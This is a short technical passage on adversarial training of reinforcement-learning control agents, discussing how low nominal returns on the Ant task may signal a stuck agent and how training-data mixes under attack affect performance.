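Nominal returns and learning curves can give early warning of a stuck agent. The warning sign is a return that levels off far below what ordinary training achieves, both with and without an attack. Nie and colleagues' tests contain a likely case. On Ant, ordinary training scored 5,548 without disturbance and 719 under the strongest attack. Tessler and colleagues' adversarial methods scored 705 and 56, even though Nie and colleagues reported the better of two methods in each test. Adversarial training removed most of the nominal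 return and added no protection. But the policies had trained against a different kind of action disturbance from the one in the test, so an unsuitable Φ could also explain the result.

To separate these explanations, the tester can retrain on the same Φ, either starting from a better policy, such as an ordinarily trained one, or strengthening the adversary gradually. If the new policy has a higher return under thorough attacks on Φ, the original agent was probably stuck. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the new run may have got stuck too.

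The mix of training data can also limit an agent's performance. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, one version of the method failed on Ant when the agent collected all its experience under attack. The paper attributes this to over-pessimism and reports that an even mix of attacked and clean readings generally works well. The limit on false readings stayed the same, so the problem was in the learning rather than the choice of Φ, and a smaller Φ would have been the wrong remedy.
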